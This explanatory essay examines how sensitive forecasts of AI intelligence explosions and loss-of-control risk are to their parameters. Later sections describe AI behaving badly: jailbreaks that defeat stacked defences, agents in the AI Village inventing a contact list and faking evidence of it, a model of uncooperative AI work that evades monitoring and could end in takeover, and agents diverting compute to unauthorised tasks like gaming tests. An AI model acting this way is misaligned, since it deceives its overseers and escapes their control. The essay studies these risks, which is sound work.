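An explosion would multiply the number of AI researchers, so its speed depends on how much they achieve by working in parallel. Two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery, and the duplicate adds almost nothing. Tadepalli represents this loss with λ, the exponent on research effort in the Jones equation from the first section. Past data determine λ only jointly with other parameters. The simulation doesn't need a separate value for λ because the two returns are ratios of growth rates. These ratios are enough to determine whether an explosion occurs, but not how quickly it unfolds.

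GATE simulates a path over time and needs a value for each exponent. Its developers take a λ of about 0.4 for human researchers from data on Stockfish, a chess program. They divide it by 1.25, a typical estimate of the ratio between the two exponents, to get 0.32 for the rate at which software improvements become harder to find. Any error in the 0.4 carries over to the 0.32.

The loss may also grow with the number of researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI), Trammell (2026) objects that a constant λ lets research go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. His example is a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. AI research has similar limits, since some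 experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating each other's work.

Trammell therefore proposes that useful research effort equals either the effort available or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. The outcome of automating research then depends on how fast those tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold.
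- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

We cannot tell from past growth rates which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so past data contain little evidence of the limit set by coordination. AIs doing research may also be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit. Even with that limit, Trammell considers a technological explosion likely once AI automates research.

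Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. Keeping the time fixed would help distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Adding Trammell's limit to Tadepalli's model could lower the 49% but not raise it. The model already requires efficiency to have grown faster than research effort for an explosion to occur, and the limit may prevent one even then. Tadepalli's model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, because it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain on that task. Including this possibility could raise the share.

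## How much depends on progress in one sector spreading to others?

Tadepalli's 49% applies to software alone, because the model holds computing hardware fixed. But AI could also help design better chips, better chips could run more AI researchers, and a richer economy could pay for more of both. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled these cross-sector spillovers in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* to find out when they make growth explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

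### Two sectors that help each other

The smallest version has two technologies, A₁ and A₂, such as software and hardware:

growth rate of A₁ ∝ A₁^(−β₁) × A₂^(φ₁)

growth rate of A₂ ∝ A₂^(−β₂) × A₁^(φ₂)

As in the Jones equation, β measures diminishing returns within a sector. The new exponent, φ, sets how much the sector gains from progress in the other one. If the number of human researchers stays constant, growth explodes when

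φ₁ × φ₂ > β₁ × β₂

Suppose both βs are 1, φ₁ is 1.2 and φ₂ is 0.9. A 10% improvement in software then supports a 9% improvement in hardware, which supports a further 10.8% improvement in software, so each round is bigger than the last. If φ₂ were 0.8, the second software improvement would be 9.6%, and progress would gradually slow.

A modeller who studies one sector in isolation has in effect set a spillover to zero. The left-hand side is then zero, and growth can't explode as long as both βs are positive. (A sector that supplies its own researchers, as automated software research does, has a lower β, and can explode alone if it falls below zero.)

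Suppose a forecaster thinks each spillover is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With both βs at 1, the condition holds in 44% of independent draws. Fixing either spillover at zero lowers that share to 0%. It also makes the other spillover look irrelevant, because varying it no longer changes the result.

### The calibrated condition

The calibrated model covers research on AI software, research on computer hardware, research in the rest of the economy, and the production of goods and services. They are linked through the AI workforce:

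AI workforce = software efficiency × hardware performance per dollar × spending on chips

Spending on chips rises with economic output. Now suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%. In a research sector where AI does a share f of the tasks, research effort grows by f%. Each 1% of progress there raises the effort needed for further progress by β%, so the technology eventually improves by f/β%. Growth explodes if the resulting gains together enlarge the AI workforce by more than the original 1%:

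f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/(β_G × labour share) + f_Y > 1

The subscripts stand for software, hardware, general research and output. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. It appears because higher productivity leads to more investment in machines and buildings, which raises output again. With a labour share of about 0.6, the terms are:

| Sector | Diminishing returns, β | Contribution to the sum if AI does every task |
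|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 |
| Production of goods and services | – | 1 |

The contributions add up to about 7.5, so growth explodes once AI does more than 13% (1/7.5) of the tasks in every sector. The threshold rises to 17% (1/6) if AI automates only software and hardware research, and to 20% (1/5) if it automates only hardware research.

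Automating software research alone brings the sum to 1 only when AI does all of it, and automating general research alone never brings it to 1. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of the economics of full automation that automating research would speed up a transformation of growth but may not produce one on its own.

AI already does more than 13% of the work in some software research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If that figure held for all software research, software would contribute 0.26 to the sum, and AI would have to do about 11% of the tasks in each of the other sectors to supply the rest. However, the figure comes from one company,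 and work done with high-level supervision may not match the model's definition of an automated task.

Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson and colleagues say that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth. They also say that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in production, but with a β of 0.2 the ratio is five. A ratio of ten would need a β of 0.1, which would lower the threshold to 8% and so conflict with the 13% threshold in the same column.

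### Which input moves the threshold?

The thresholds below come from changing one input of the condition at a time and leaving the others at their central values. They are not results from the paper.

| Input | Range tried | Threshold for equal automation in every sector |
|---|---|---|
| Software β | 0.5 to 2 | 12% to 14% |
| Hardware β | 0.1 to 1 | 8% to 28% |
| General research β | 2 to 5 | 13% to 14% |
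| Labour share | 0.5 to 0.7 | 13% throughout |

Hardware affects the sum most because it supplies 5 of the 7.5 points and β is in the denominator. Halving the hardware β from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 5 to the sum, while halving the software β from 1 to 0.5 adds only 1.

The inputs also interact. If the hardware β is 1, hardware contributes much less and software matters more, so increasing the software β from 0.5 to 2 raises the threshold from 22% to 33%. A modeller who varied the software β only at the central hardware estimate would miss most of this effect.

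The table has no row for the strength of the spillovers because the condition has no parameter for it. In the formula for the AI workforce, doubling hardware performance doubles the workforce. The threshold would be 20% if only half of each proportional gain in hardware carried over to the workforce, and 39% if none did. Assuming that the full gain carries over therefore matters as much as the choice of the hardware β, and the published thresholds don't show any uncertainty about that assumption.

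### How well supported are the estimates?

The calibration's estimates of diminishing returns draw on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on research productivity and by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models. Researchers often report the inverse of β, called the returns to research effort, so a software β of 1 corresponds to returns of 1.

The evidence on software is mixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives returns of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. Chess has unusually good data because Stockfish's developers record both the number of tests they run and how much each change improves play. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates exceed 1, but each is based on a single data point. More recently, Ho and Whitfill got central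 estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They warn that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

These estimates already include spillovers. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, past software returns came partly from better hardware, and a modeller who uses them in a model with fixed hardware is counting the effect of improvements that the model rules out.

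For general research, Bloom and colleagues found returns of about 0.32 for the US economy, which gives the β of 3.1. Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25, or a β of 4. The difference is large for forecasting ordinary economic growth, but it moves the 13% threshold by less than half a percentage point.

The hardware estimate deserves the most scrutiny because it reflects decades of unusually steady progress in chips, when people did all the research. A forecaster who expects chips to approach physical limits should use a higher β, but the historical record doesn't show how much higher.

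Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also judged hardware the stronger source of acceleration. It gave about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. This adds little independent support for the calibration, because the piece was based on forthcoming mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the model's four creators.

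### What the six-year simulation assumes

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation assumes this level of automation, so it doesn't forecast when AI will reach it.

Putting these shares into the condition gives 1 + 0.05 × 6.54, or about 1.33. Without the 5% automation outside software, the sum would be exactly 1 and growth would not explode. About three-quarters of the 0.33 that this automation adds comes from hardware research.

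Here the software estimate matters more than the hardware one, the reverse of their order in the table of thresholds. Raising the hardware β from 0.2 to 1 still leaves a sum of 1.13, but raising the software β from 1 to 2 instead reduces the sum to 0.83, and the explosion disappears. The explosion requires software returns of at least 0.67, which is only about one standard error below the chess estimate. The most important parameter therefore depends on where automation happens, and a ranking that assumes equal automation would mislead someone studying an economy where software research is automated first.

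The sum determines whether growth explodes, but not how soon. Davidson and colleagues warn that close to the threshold, an explosion may take many decades. In a one-equation model where every 1% of progress raises the growth rate by ε%, progress reaches infinity after 1/(ε × initial growth rate) years. Starting from growth of 50% a year, that takes about 7 years if ε is 0.3 and 67 years if ε is 0.03. Small errors in a spillover can therefore move the date a great deal without changing whether growth explodes.

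Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite. Modellers usually think their equations will stop describing reality before the date at which the equations reach infinity. Ord also shows that the standard equations leave out the time a feedback loop takes. If every round takes at least some fixed time, progress can accelerate enormously but can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large the gain in each round.

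Delay is a particular problem for hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can use improved AI software for further research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Hardware contributes the most to the 13% threshold but is one of the slowest sectors to pass on its gains, and the condition doesn't include this delay.

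### Slow sectors that hold back the rest

Links between sectors can also slow growth if one sector needs what another can't supply fast enough. The equations behind the 13% threshold leave out this possibility because they use a Cobb-Douglas form, in which 1% more AI workers always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human work becomes.

Several economists argue that this is too generous. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that hard-to-improve sectors limit growth even if AI could in principle generate ideas by itself. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar conclusion with a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. As AI workers become abundant, each additional one achieves less, and the boost to growth fades.

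Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in a sector, with as much work going into each automated task as into each human one. With the Cobb-Douglas form, a 1% larger AI workforce raises the sector's output by 0.2%, however large that workforce becomes. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 instead, the gain also starts at 0.2% but falls to 0.02% once the AI workforce has grown tenfold. In that case, hardware research that began just above its 20% threshold would soon fall far below it.

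Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but reply that fast enough automation can offset them. In the same example, keeping the effect at 0.2% requires AI to do 44% of the tasks by the time its workforce has grown tenfold, 71% after hundredfold growth and 89% after thousandfold growth. Whether growth explodes then depends on whether the share of tasks AI can do rises fast enough as its workforce grows.

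The reply shows only that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion, not that they won't. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Korinek, call the evidence on this point indirect. They say that nobody has empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly those tasks will limit progress. A forecaster who uses the 13% threshold without this caveat has fixed the elasticity of substitution at 1, the value at which bottlenecks stop mattering.

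### When the spillover is data

AI can also spread between sectors through what it learns on the job. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which every task generates data as people or machines do it, and data from one task can help AI perform another. The productivity of machines in a task rises with the data available for it, but with diminishing returns:

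productivity ∝ (effective data)^η, with η between 0 and 1

A task's effective data is a weighted sum of the data from all tasks, and the weights describe the spillovers. The breadth of the spillovers is how many other tasks have data that helps with a given task, and the depth is how much the data from each one helps.

Without spillovers, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If it is below 1/η, AI eventually automates every task. If it is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, automation can stop short, because the tasks with the most data attract the most machines, which then generate more data for those tasks. But if data can spill over from every task to every other, even through a chain of intermediate tasks, AI eventually automates every task at any elasticity. Setting spillovers to zero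 can therefore change the long-run result from full to partial automation in this model too.

Breadth and depth affect the speed differently. Farboodi and colleagues simulated both with the capital stock held fixed:

- **Tasks that need one another.** Greater breadth makes little difference, because the economy already spreads its data fairly evenly across tasks. Greater depth gives automation a one-time boost.
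- **Tasks that easily replace one another.** Greater breadth makes a dramatic difference, because data-poor tasks can draw on data that would otherwise stay concentrated in a few others. Greater depth also helps, but less.

A modeller who represented spillovers with a single strength parameter could vary it widely and still miss the feature that matters.

More spillover among some tasks can delay automation in others. Suppose AI first automates a core of data-rich tasks, such as programming, whose data is of little use in the rest of the economy. If data from each core task becomes more useful for the others, machines become more productive in the core and more expensive to use elsewhere. When tasks are substitutes, this can delay automation in the wider economy. A test that varied all the spillovers together could hide this effect.

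With capital fixed, spillovers raise the level of automation but don't change its long-run pace. With or without them, the human share of tasks eventually falls in proportion to time^(−η/(1 − η)), so the last tasks take a long time to automate. If η is 0.2, the value in the simulations, each halving of the share takes 15 times as long as all the time that has already passed. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, however, output becomes infinite in finite time even without spillovers between tasks, because more machines generate more data and more data makes machines more productive.

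There is little evidence on how data spillovers work in practice. Farboodi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained on one classification task also improved on similar tasks with unfamiliar data, but had mixed results on different kinds of tasks. This suggests that spillovers are stronger between similar tasks. The experiments don't measure how much a model that learns from office work would improve at surgery or construction, and a forecast for the whole economy would need that kind of estimate.

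## How much depends on whether coordination breaks down?

The models in the preceding sections describe how fast AI could advance if research continues uninterrupted. Coordination can break down in three ways. States or companies may abandon a joint restraint, such as a limit on training runs. Several safeguards may fail at once. AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, may amplify one another's errors. Each of these can change an estimate of risk severalfold, but we lack good measurements of how often they happen.

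### What the record shows

Weapons treaties provide the closest record of joint restraint. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 members. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly running a large weapons programme. Counting withdrawals therefore gives a low rate of breakdown, while counting secret breaches gives a higher and much less certain one. Neither rate is a good guide to AI companies, which compete for customers and can change their plans within weeks.

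The evidence on safeguards is more direct, but there is little of it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. In all fifteen pairs the testers could measure, the two defences tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Almost all the correlation disappeared when the testers grouped the results by difficulty, which suggests that some attacks were hard for every defence. The testers could not identify the mechanism, and they tested only one model against one attacker.

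Using different AI models doesn't make failures independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote code for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

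Measurements of how much AI agents amplify errors depend heavily on how the agents are organised. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately with no check on their outputs, but only 4.4-fold when a central agent checked them. Compared with a single agent, teams performed from 81% better to 70% worse, depending on the task and the design.

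*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such error spread. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in a public experiment called the AI Village. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The case shows that the failure can happen even among different models, but not how often.

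### Four safeguards that each fail half the time

Suppose an accident requires four safeguards to fail, and each fails in half of all situations. If the failures are independent, all four fail in 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of situations. Now suppose a fifth of situations are hard, and each safeguard fails in 90% of those and in 40% of the rest. Each still fails half the time overall (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5), but the chance that all four fail is

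0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.4⁴ = 15.2%

The hard situations account for 86% of these joint failures. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because each would fail 50% of the time, as expected. A developer who tested only in the easier situations would predict a joint failure rate of 2.6%, about a sixth of the true figure.

The difference is far larger with many reliable safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively conclude that many of them share ways of failing.

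Developers may be unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the money or performance lost in making a system safe. A company that leaves a joint-restraint agreement so it can release products sooner may also cut its testing, monitoring and security. A forecaster who treats the collapse of the agreement and the failure of safeguards as independent will therefore underestimate how often they happen together.

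### A narrow band around 12.8%

A June 2026 preprint estimates a 12.8% probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% band of 11.3% to 14.4%. The calculation covers six threats, such as deceptive AI and malicious misuse, each with two or three barriers. It multiplies the probability of each threat by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six results. For deceptive AI, the most likely values give 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%. The band comes from a Monte Carlo simulation of 1,000 runs that drew each input from a range, and it covers estimates of the probability, not dates or outcomes.

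The preprint assumes independence in two places. It draws the 23 inputs independently, which narrows the band if they tend to rise and fall together. It also multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities, which lowers the central estimate because it treats a situation that defeats one barrier as no more likely than any other to defeat the next.

The following alternatives use the preprint's own input ranges but are not results from it:

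| Assumption | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
| Independent inputs and failures, as published | 12.8% (90% band 11.3% to 14.4%) |
| All inputs rise and fall together | 90% band 6.4% to 23.5% |
| In a fifth of situations, every barrier is 1.5 times as likely to fail as its average | About 15% |
| Barriers on each path fail together as often as their rates allow | About 39% |

In the third row, barriers are 0.875 times as likely to fail in the remaining situations, which keeps their average failure rates the same. Even this moderate dependence puts the estimate above the published band. Although perfect dependence is unrealistic, independence is too, because most of the barriers would be less reliable against a more capable AI.

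The preprint's sensitivity analysis also gives reason to doubt the band. Setting the probabilities of all six threats to the low ends of their ranges gives a result of 8.2%, and setting them to the high ends gives 17.9%. Both are well outside the 90% band. The high ends add up to 128%, which is impossible for threats that the preprint treats as mutually exclusive.

A broken agreement could do more damage than the sensitivity analysis suggests. Changing the reliability of international governance alone moves the total by only 5 to 6% of its value, because governance is a barrier to two threats. But limits on computing power, a barrier to three threats, also depend on international enforcement. If a broken agreement disabled both barriers, the same inputs would give a probability of about 28%.

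The narrow band therefore reflects fixed assumptions much more than knowledge. The preprint notes that correlated failures could raise the risk, but still presents the narrow band as a sign of robust results. One expert survey it cites gives a range of 10% to 80% for loss of control. Combining uncertain judgements in a simulation cannot by itself make the result more certain than the judgements, and running more simulations would only estimate the published band more precisely.

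### When agents copy one another

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a formula for the harm done by a group of agents that respond to one another:

average harm = (common shock + average individual error) / (1 − λ)

A common shock affects all the agents at once, as a faulty update to a model they share would. The responsiveness λ is the share of the other agents' average harm that each agent adds to its own. If λ is 0.5, a shock of 1 causes a further 0.5 as agents respond to one another, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2.

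| λ | Amplifier, 1/(1 − λ) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

If λ is 0.1 higher than estimated, the result rises by 14% when the estimate is 0.2 but doubles when it is 0.8. The uncertainty is also skewed toward higher values. If λ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the amplifier ranges from 3.3 to 10 and averages 5.5, compared with 5 when λ is fixed at 0.8.

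Without a common shock, individual errors in a large group average out, so constant responsiveness (λ) raises the average harm without making it less predictable. But if agents copy one another more under stress, the group can fail collectively even if every agent runs on a different model. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, λ rises from 0.1 in normal conditions to 0.6 under stress, which makes the average harm 2.25 times as large.

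Nobody has tested whether λ rises under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models took the place of financial professionals in a trading game. The models followed their own information in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals, which suggests a low λ. But after the experimenters told them to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. λ therefore depends partly on operators' instructions. It is also hard to estimate from accident records, because agents that copy one another and agents that suffer the same shock can produce the same pattern. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameter values illustrative.

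*From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of errors among cooperating language models, finds that an error initially spreads if the rate at which agents adopt it, multiplied by a measure of how closely they are connected, exceeds the rate at which they correct it. Near that threshold, measuring any of these three numbers slightly wrong can change whether the study's model predicts that the error will spread or stay contained.

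### EleutherAI's model of control over AI

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has built a model in which control over AI erodes gradually. It divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into two competing pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work makes oversight harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself, and cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Once AI does nearly all the work, the central equation is:

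new uncooperative work = (1 − share fixed) × (leakage × cooperative work + self-propagation × uncooperative work)

The "share fixed" is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both detected and learned to prevent. At the start, 5% of AI work is uncooperative, developers detect half of the misbehaviour, and the share fixed is 28%. EleutherAI sets leakage at 0.062. It sets self-propagation at 1, which means uncooperative work reproduces itself as well as cooperative work does.

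With these central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. Leakage without self-propagation would keep it near 5%, so feedback multiplies it about fivefold, the same as Nagaraj and Lee's amplifier when λ is 0.8. Part of the feedback comes from weaker monitoring, because uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection. By the time their share reaches 25%, the equations imply that developers detect only about 34% of misbehaviour and have fixed 19%.

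EleutherAI also ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It drew seven inputs independently, held the others fixed, and rejected combinations in which detection changed implausibly fast. In 35% of the simulated futures, the uncooperative share ended below 10%, a somewhat arbitrary threshold that EleutherAI uses to mark high risk. EleutherAI published separate 85% bands for futures that ended below and above this threshold, so neither band shows the full spread across all simulated futures.

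Leakage and self-propagation have the largest effects. Starting from the central values, any one of these changes would bring the uncooperative share below 10%:

- Leakage is half the central estimate.
- Self-propagation is below 0.7.
- Developers do about three times as much monitoring.
- Developers fix known problems about six times as fast.

The simulation doesn't cover all of these possibilities. It draws self-propagation from 0.85 to 1.35, so no simulated future has a value below 0.7. It also fixes the speed of repairs at 1.27, although the evidence EleutherAI collected ranges from 1.1 to 2.0. On the central path, a speed below 1.27 leads to a complete takeover. But fixing the initial uncooperative share at 5% has little effect on the long-run result, because the model approaches the same final share from different starting points.

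The assumptions behind the equations matter at least as much. EleutherAI treats all current misbehaviour as self-propagating, which it admits is not true today but expects to become closer to true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads itself, the final uncooperative share is about 1.5% instead of 25%. If leakage and self-propagation fluctuate instead of staying constant, the proportion of futures below the line falls from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

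The model also assumes that policy never changes, so the 35% forecast is conditional on that. Companies and governments could respond to warning signs, which appear informative but unreliable in the model. When AI contributes as much as people to AI development, the chance of staying below the line rises from 35% to 60% if developers observe no more misbehaviour than today, and falls to 29% if they observe more.

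### A switch or a probability?

A forecaster can treat a breakdown as a switch between separate scenarios or include its probability in a single forecast. Suppose the milestone in the doublings example has a median of 4 years and a 90% band of 2.9 to 5.6 years if companies race. If they keep to an agreement, everything takes twice as long, so the median is 8 years and the band is 5.8 to 11.1. Used as a switch, the agreement leaves these as two conditional forecasts. Combining them gives a result that depends on the probability of a breakdown:

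| Probability that the agreement breaks down | 90% band | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 to 10.9 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 3.1 to 10.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 80% | 2.9 to 9.2 years | 4.3 years |

The combined band is much wider than either conditional band, and its ends move less than the median when the probability of breakdown changes. The median can be misleading because, at a 50% chance of breakdown, it falls between the two likely outcomes, and the milestone has only about an 8% chance of arriving within half a year of it.

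The case for treating breakdown as a switch, with a separate forecast for each outcome, is strongest when the reader can influence whether coordination breaks down. For example, a government deciding whether to join an agreement could not see the effect of its decision in an average of the two forecasts. A switch also avoids inventing a rate of breakdown where the record is poor.

But modelling scenarios separately can leave out combinations of them. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* models the economic effects of five kinds of catastrophe, including runaway AI and a world war. In its model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years. If three to five occur together and modestly worsen one another, the economy declines on a path towards human extinction. That result depends on the assumed interaction, but modelling each catastrophe alone would have ruled it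 out.

Someone who can't influence whether coordination breaks down, such as an insurer or a small country, needs the probability of a breakdown to estimate the total risk. Uncertainty about that probability doesn't change the forecast for a single event if the average stays the same. For example, a forecaster who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80% should make the same forecast as one who is sure it is 50%. But when several safeguards share the same uncertain failure rate, using the average rate understates the chance that all of them fail, as in the example of the four safeguards.

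A switch also suits agreements, which are usually either in force or not, better than AI systems, which can be uncooperative to any degree. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, one generation of AI is not hostile to its developers, but its successor is. To reproduce this jump, EleutherAI had to raise leakage from 0.062 to 0.9. Monitoring and repairs then both had to improve 30-fold to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. EleutherAI thinks leakage probably changes too much in *AI 2027* and too little in its own model.

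When a breakdown has two clear outcomes, the most useful forecast gives a conditional band for each and states the probability separately. Readers who disagree with the probability can then recombine the bands using their own, which a single combined band would not allow.

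## Where do the ranges come from when nobody has measured the parameter?

Combining the forecasts for a kept and a broken agreement requires a probability of breakdown, and no record of past agreements supplies one. Modellers usually fill such gaps by asking experts, combining studies that disagree or borrowing figures from a similar process, and some have begun to ask language models. Modellers then have to choose a distribution, which sets how likely each value in the range is, and that choice can change the forecast as much as the range can.

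### Asking experts

In structured expert elicitation, an organiser typically asks several experts separately for a low, a central and a high value. The organiser also asks them questions with known answers to find out whose ranges are too narrow, and may give those experts' estimates less weight. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends calibrated elicitation for AI risks and recommends that modellers account for how the inputs depend on one another.

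Calibration matters because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of US stock market returns from financial executives over ten years. The actual returns fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. If the forecasts were centred correctly and the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the returns.

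Those executives had decades of market data and could soon see how wrong they had been. Experts asked about the last 1% of AI research tasks have no comparable data and no quick feedback. Calibration questions help only if people who judge known quantities well also judge unprecedented ones well, which is hard to check.

Experts also can't give a range for an event that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts cannot list the possible events. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. A US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, in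 a scenario that specifies the street corner and wind direction. Repeating the exercise lengthens the list of imagined events but cannot show that the list is complete.

### Combining studies that disagree

Averaging studies can produce a narrow range around a value that none of them supports. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily research labour can replace computing power were 2.58 and −0.10, with standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42. The usual formula for combining independent estimates gives more weight to the more precise one, and yields 0.67 with a standard error of 0.35. The combined estimate looks more certain than either original, even though the two conflict.

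A modeller could instead pick one of the two estimates at random in each run and draw a value from its error range. This raises the standard deviation about fourfold, to 1.45. The chance that the parameter exceeds 1, the threshold for a plausible software intelligence explosion, rises from 18% to 50%. That 50% comes almost entirely from giving the two estimates equal weight, so it depends on a judgement about which way of measuring computing power is right. Tadepalli's pooled estimate of efficiency growth has the same weakness as the averaging formula.

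### Borrowing from a similar process

A company that has just installed an AI system has little data on its failures but may have years of data on the system it replaced. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, describes two ways to use such records:

- **Adjust the tail.** The modeller keeps the old distribution for most runs but, with a small probability ε, draws from a distribution with much more extreme values.
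- **Borrow, then update.** The modeller starts with the old distribution, re-estimates its parameters as AI data arrive, and tests whether its shape still fits.

Perrier illustrates the approach with a hypothetical business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In the example, AI reduces the average picking time from 10 units to 8 but has a 2% chance of an extreme delay. Perrier simulates the business with two models. One links the times and errors at each stage through correlations, and the other moves the business between working and failed states. The totals below represent cost or time in arbitrary units, so they can be compared only within the same model.

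| | No AI | AI picks goods | AI at all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation model, average | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Correlation model, average of worst 5% | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Failure-state model, average | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Failure-state model, average of worst 5% | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

AI picking improves both the average and the worst outcomes in the first model and worsens both in the second. Perrier chose the inputs for illustration, so these results are not evidence about real warehouses.

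The borrowed data are also least informative about rare failures, which are the main concern. A company would need about 150 uses without an extreme delay before it could reject a 2% failure rate with 95% confidence. Until then, ε is a guess, and mistakes in a guessed tail can go unnoticed. Perrier's AI forecaster normally makes errors that average about 8% in size, with a 2% chance of drawing from a distribution meant to represent extreme errors. But that distribution averages only 3.7%, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller than the normal ones.

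### Asking language models

Language models can answer an elicitation questionnaire in minutes. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) used them to estimate parameters for an economic model in which AI agents divert some of a firm's computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as gaming a test. In the model, this diversion raises the risk of a common loss, an event that destroys at least 5% of the economy's output.

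Pinter collected twelve assessments, three from each of four AI models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. The AI models considered 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no risk of a common loss, how likely such a loss would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after it. Pinter put each set of central answers into the economic model and held its other parameters fixed. The resulting diversion ranged from 1.01% to 6.63% of capacity. The probability of a common loss varied 13-fold, from 0.10% to 1.33%.

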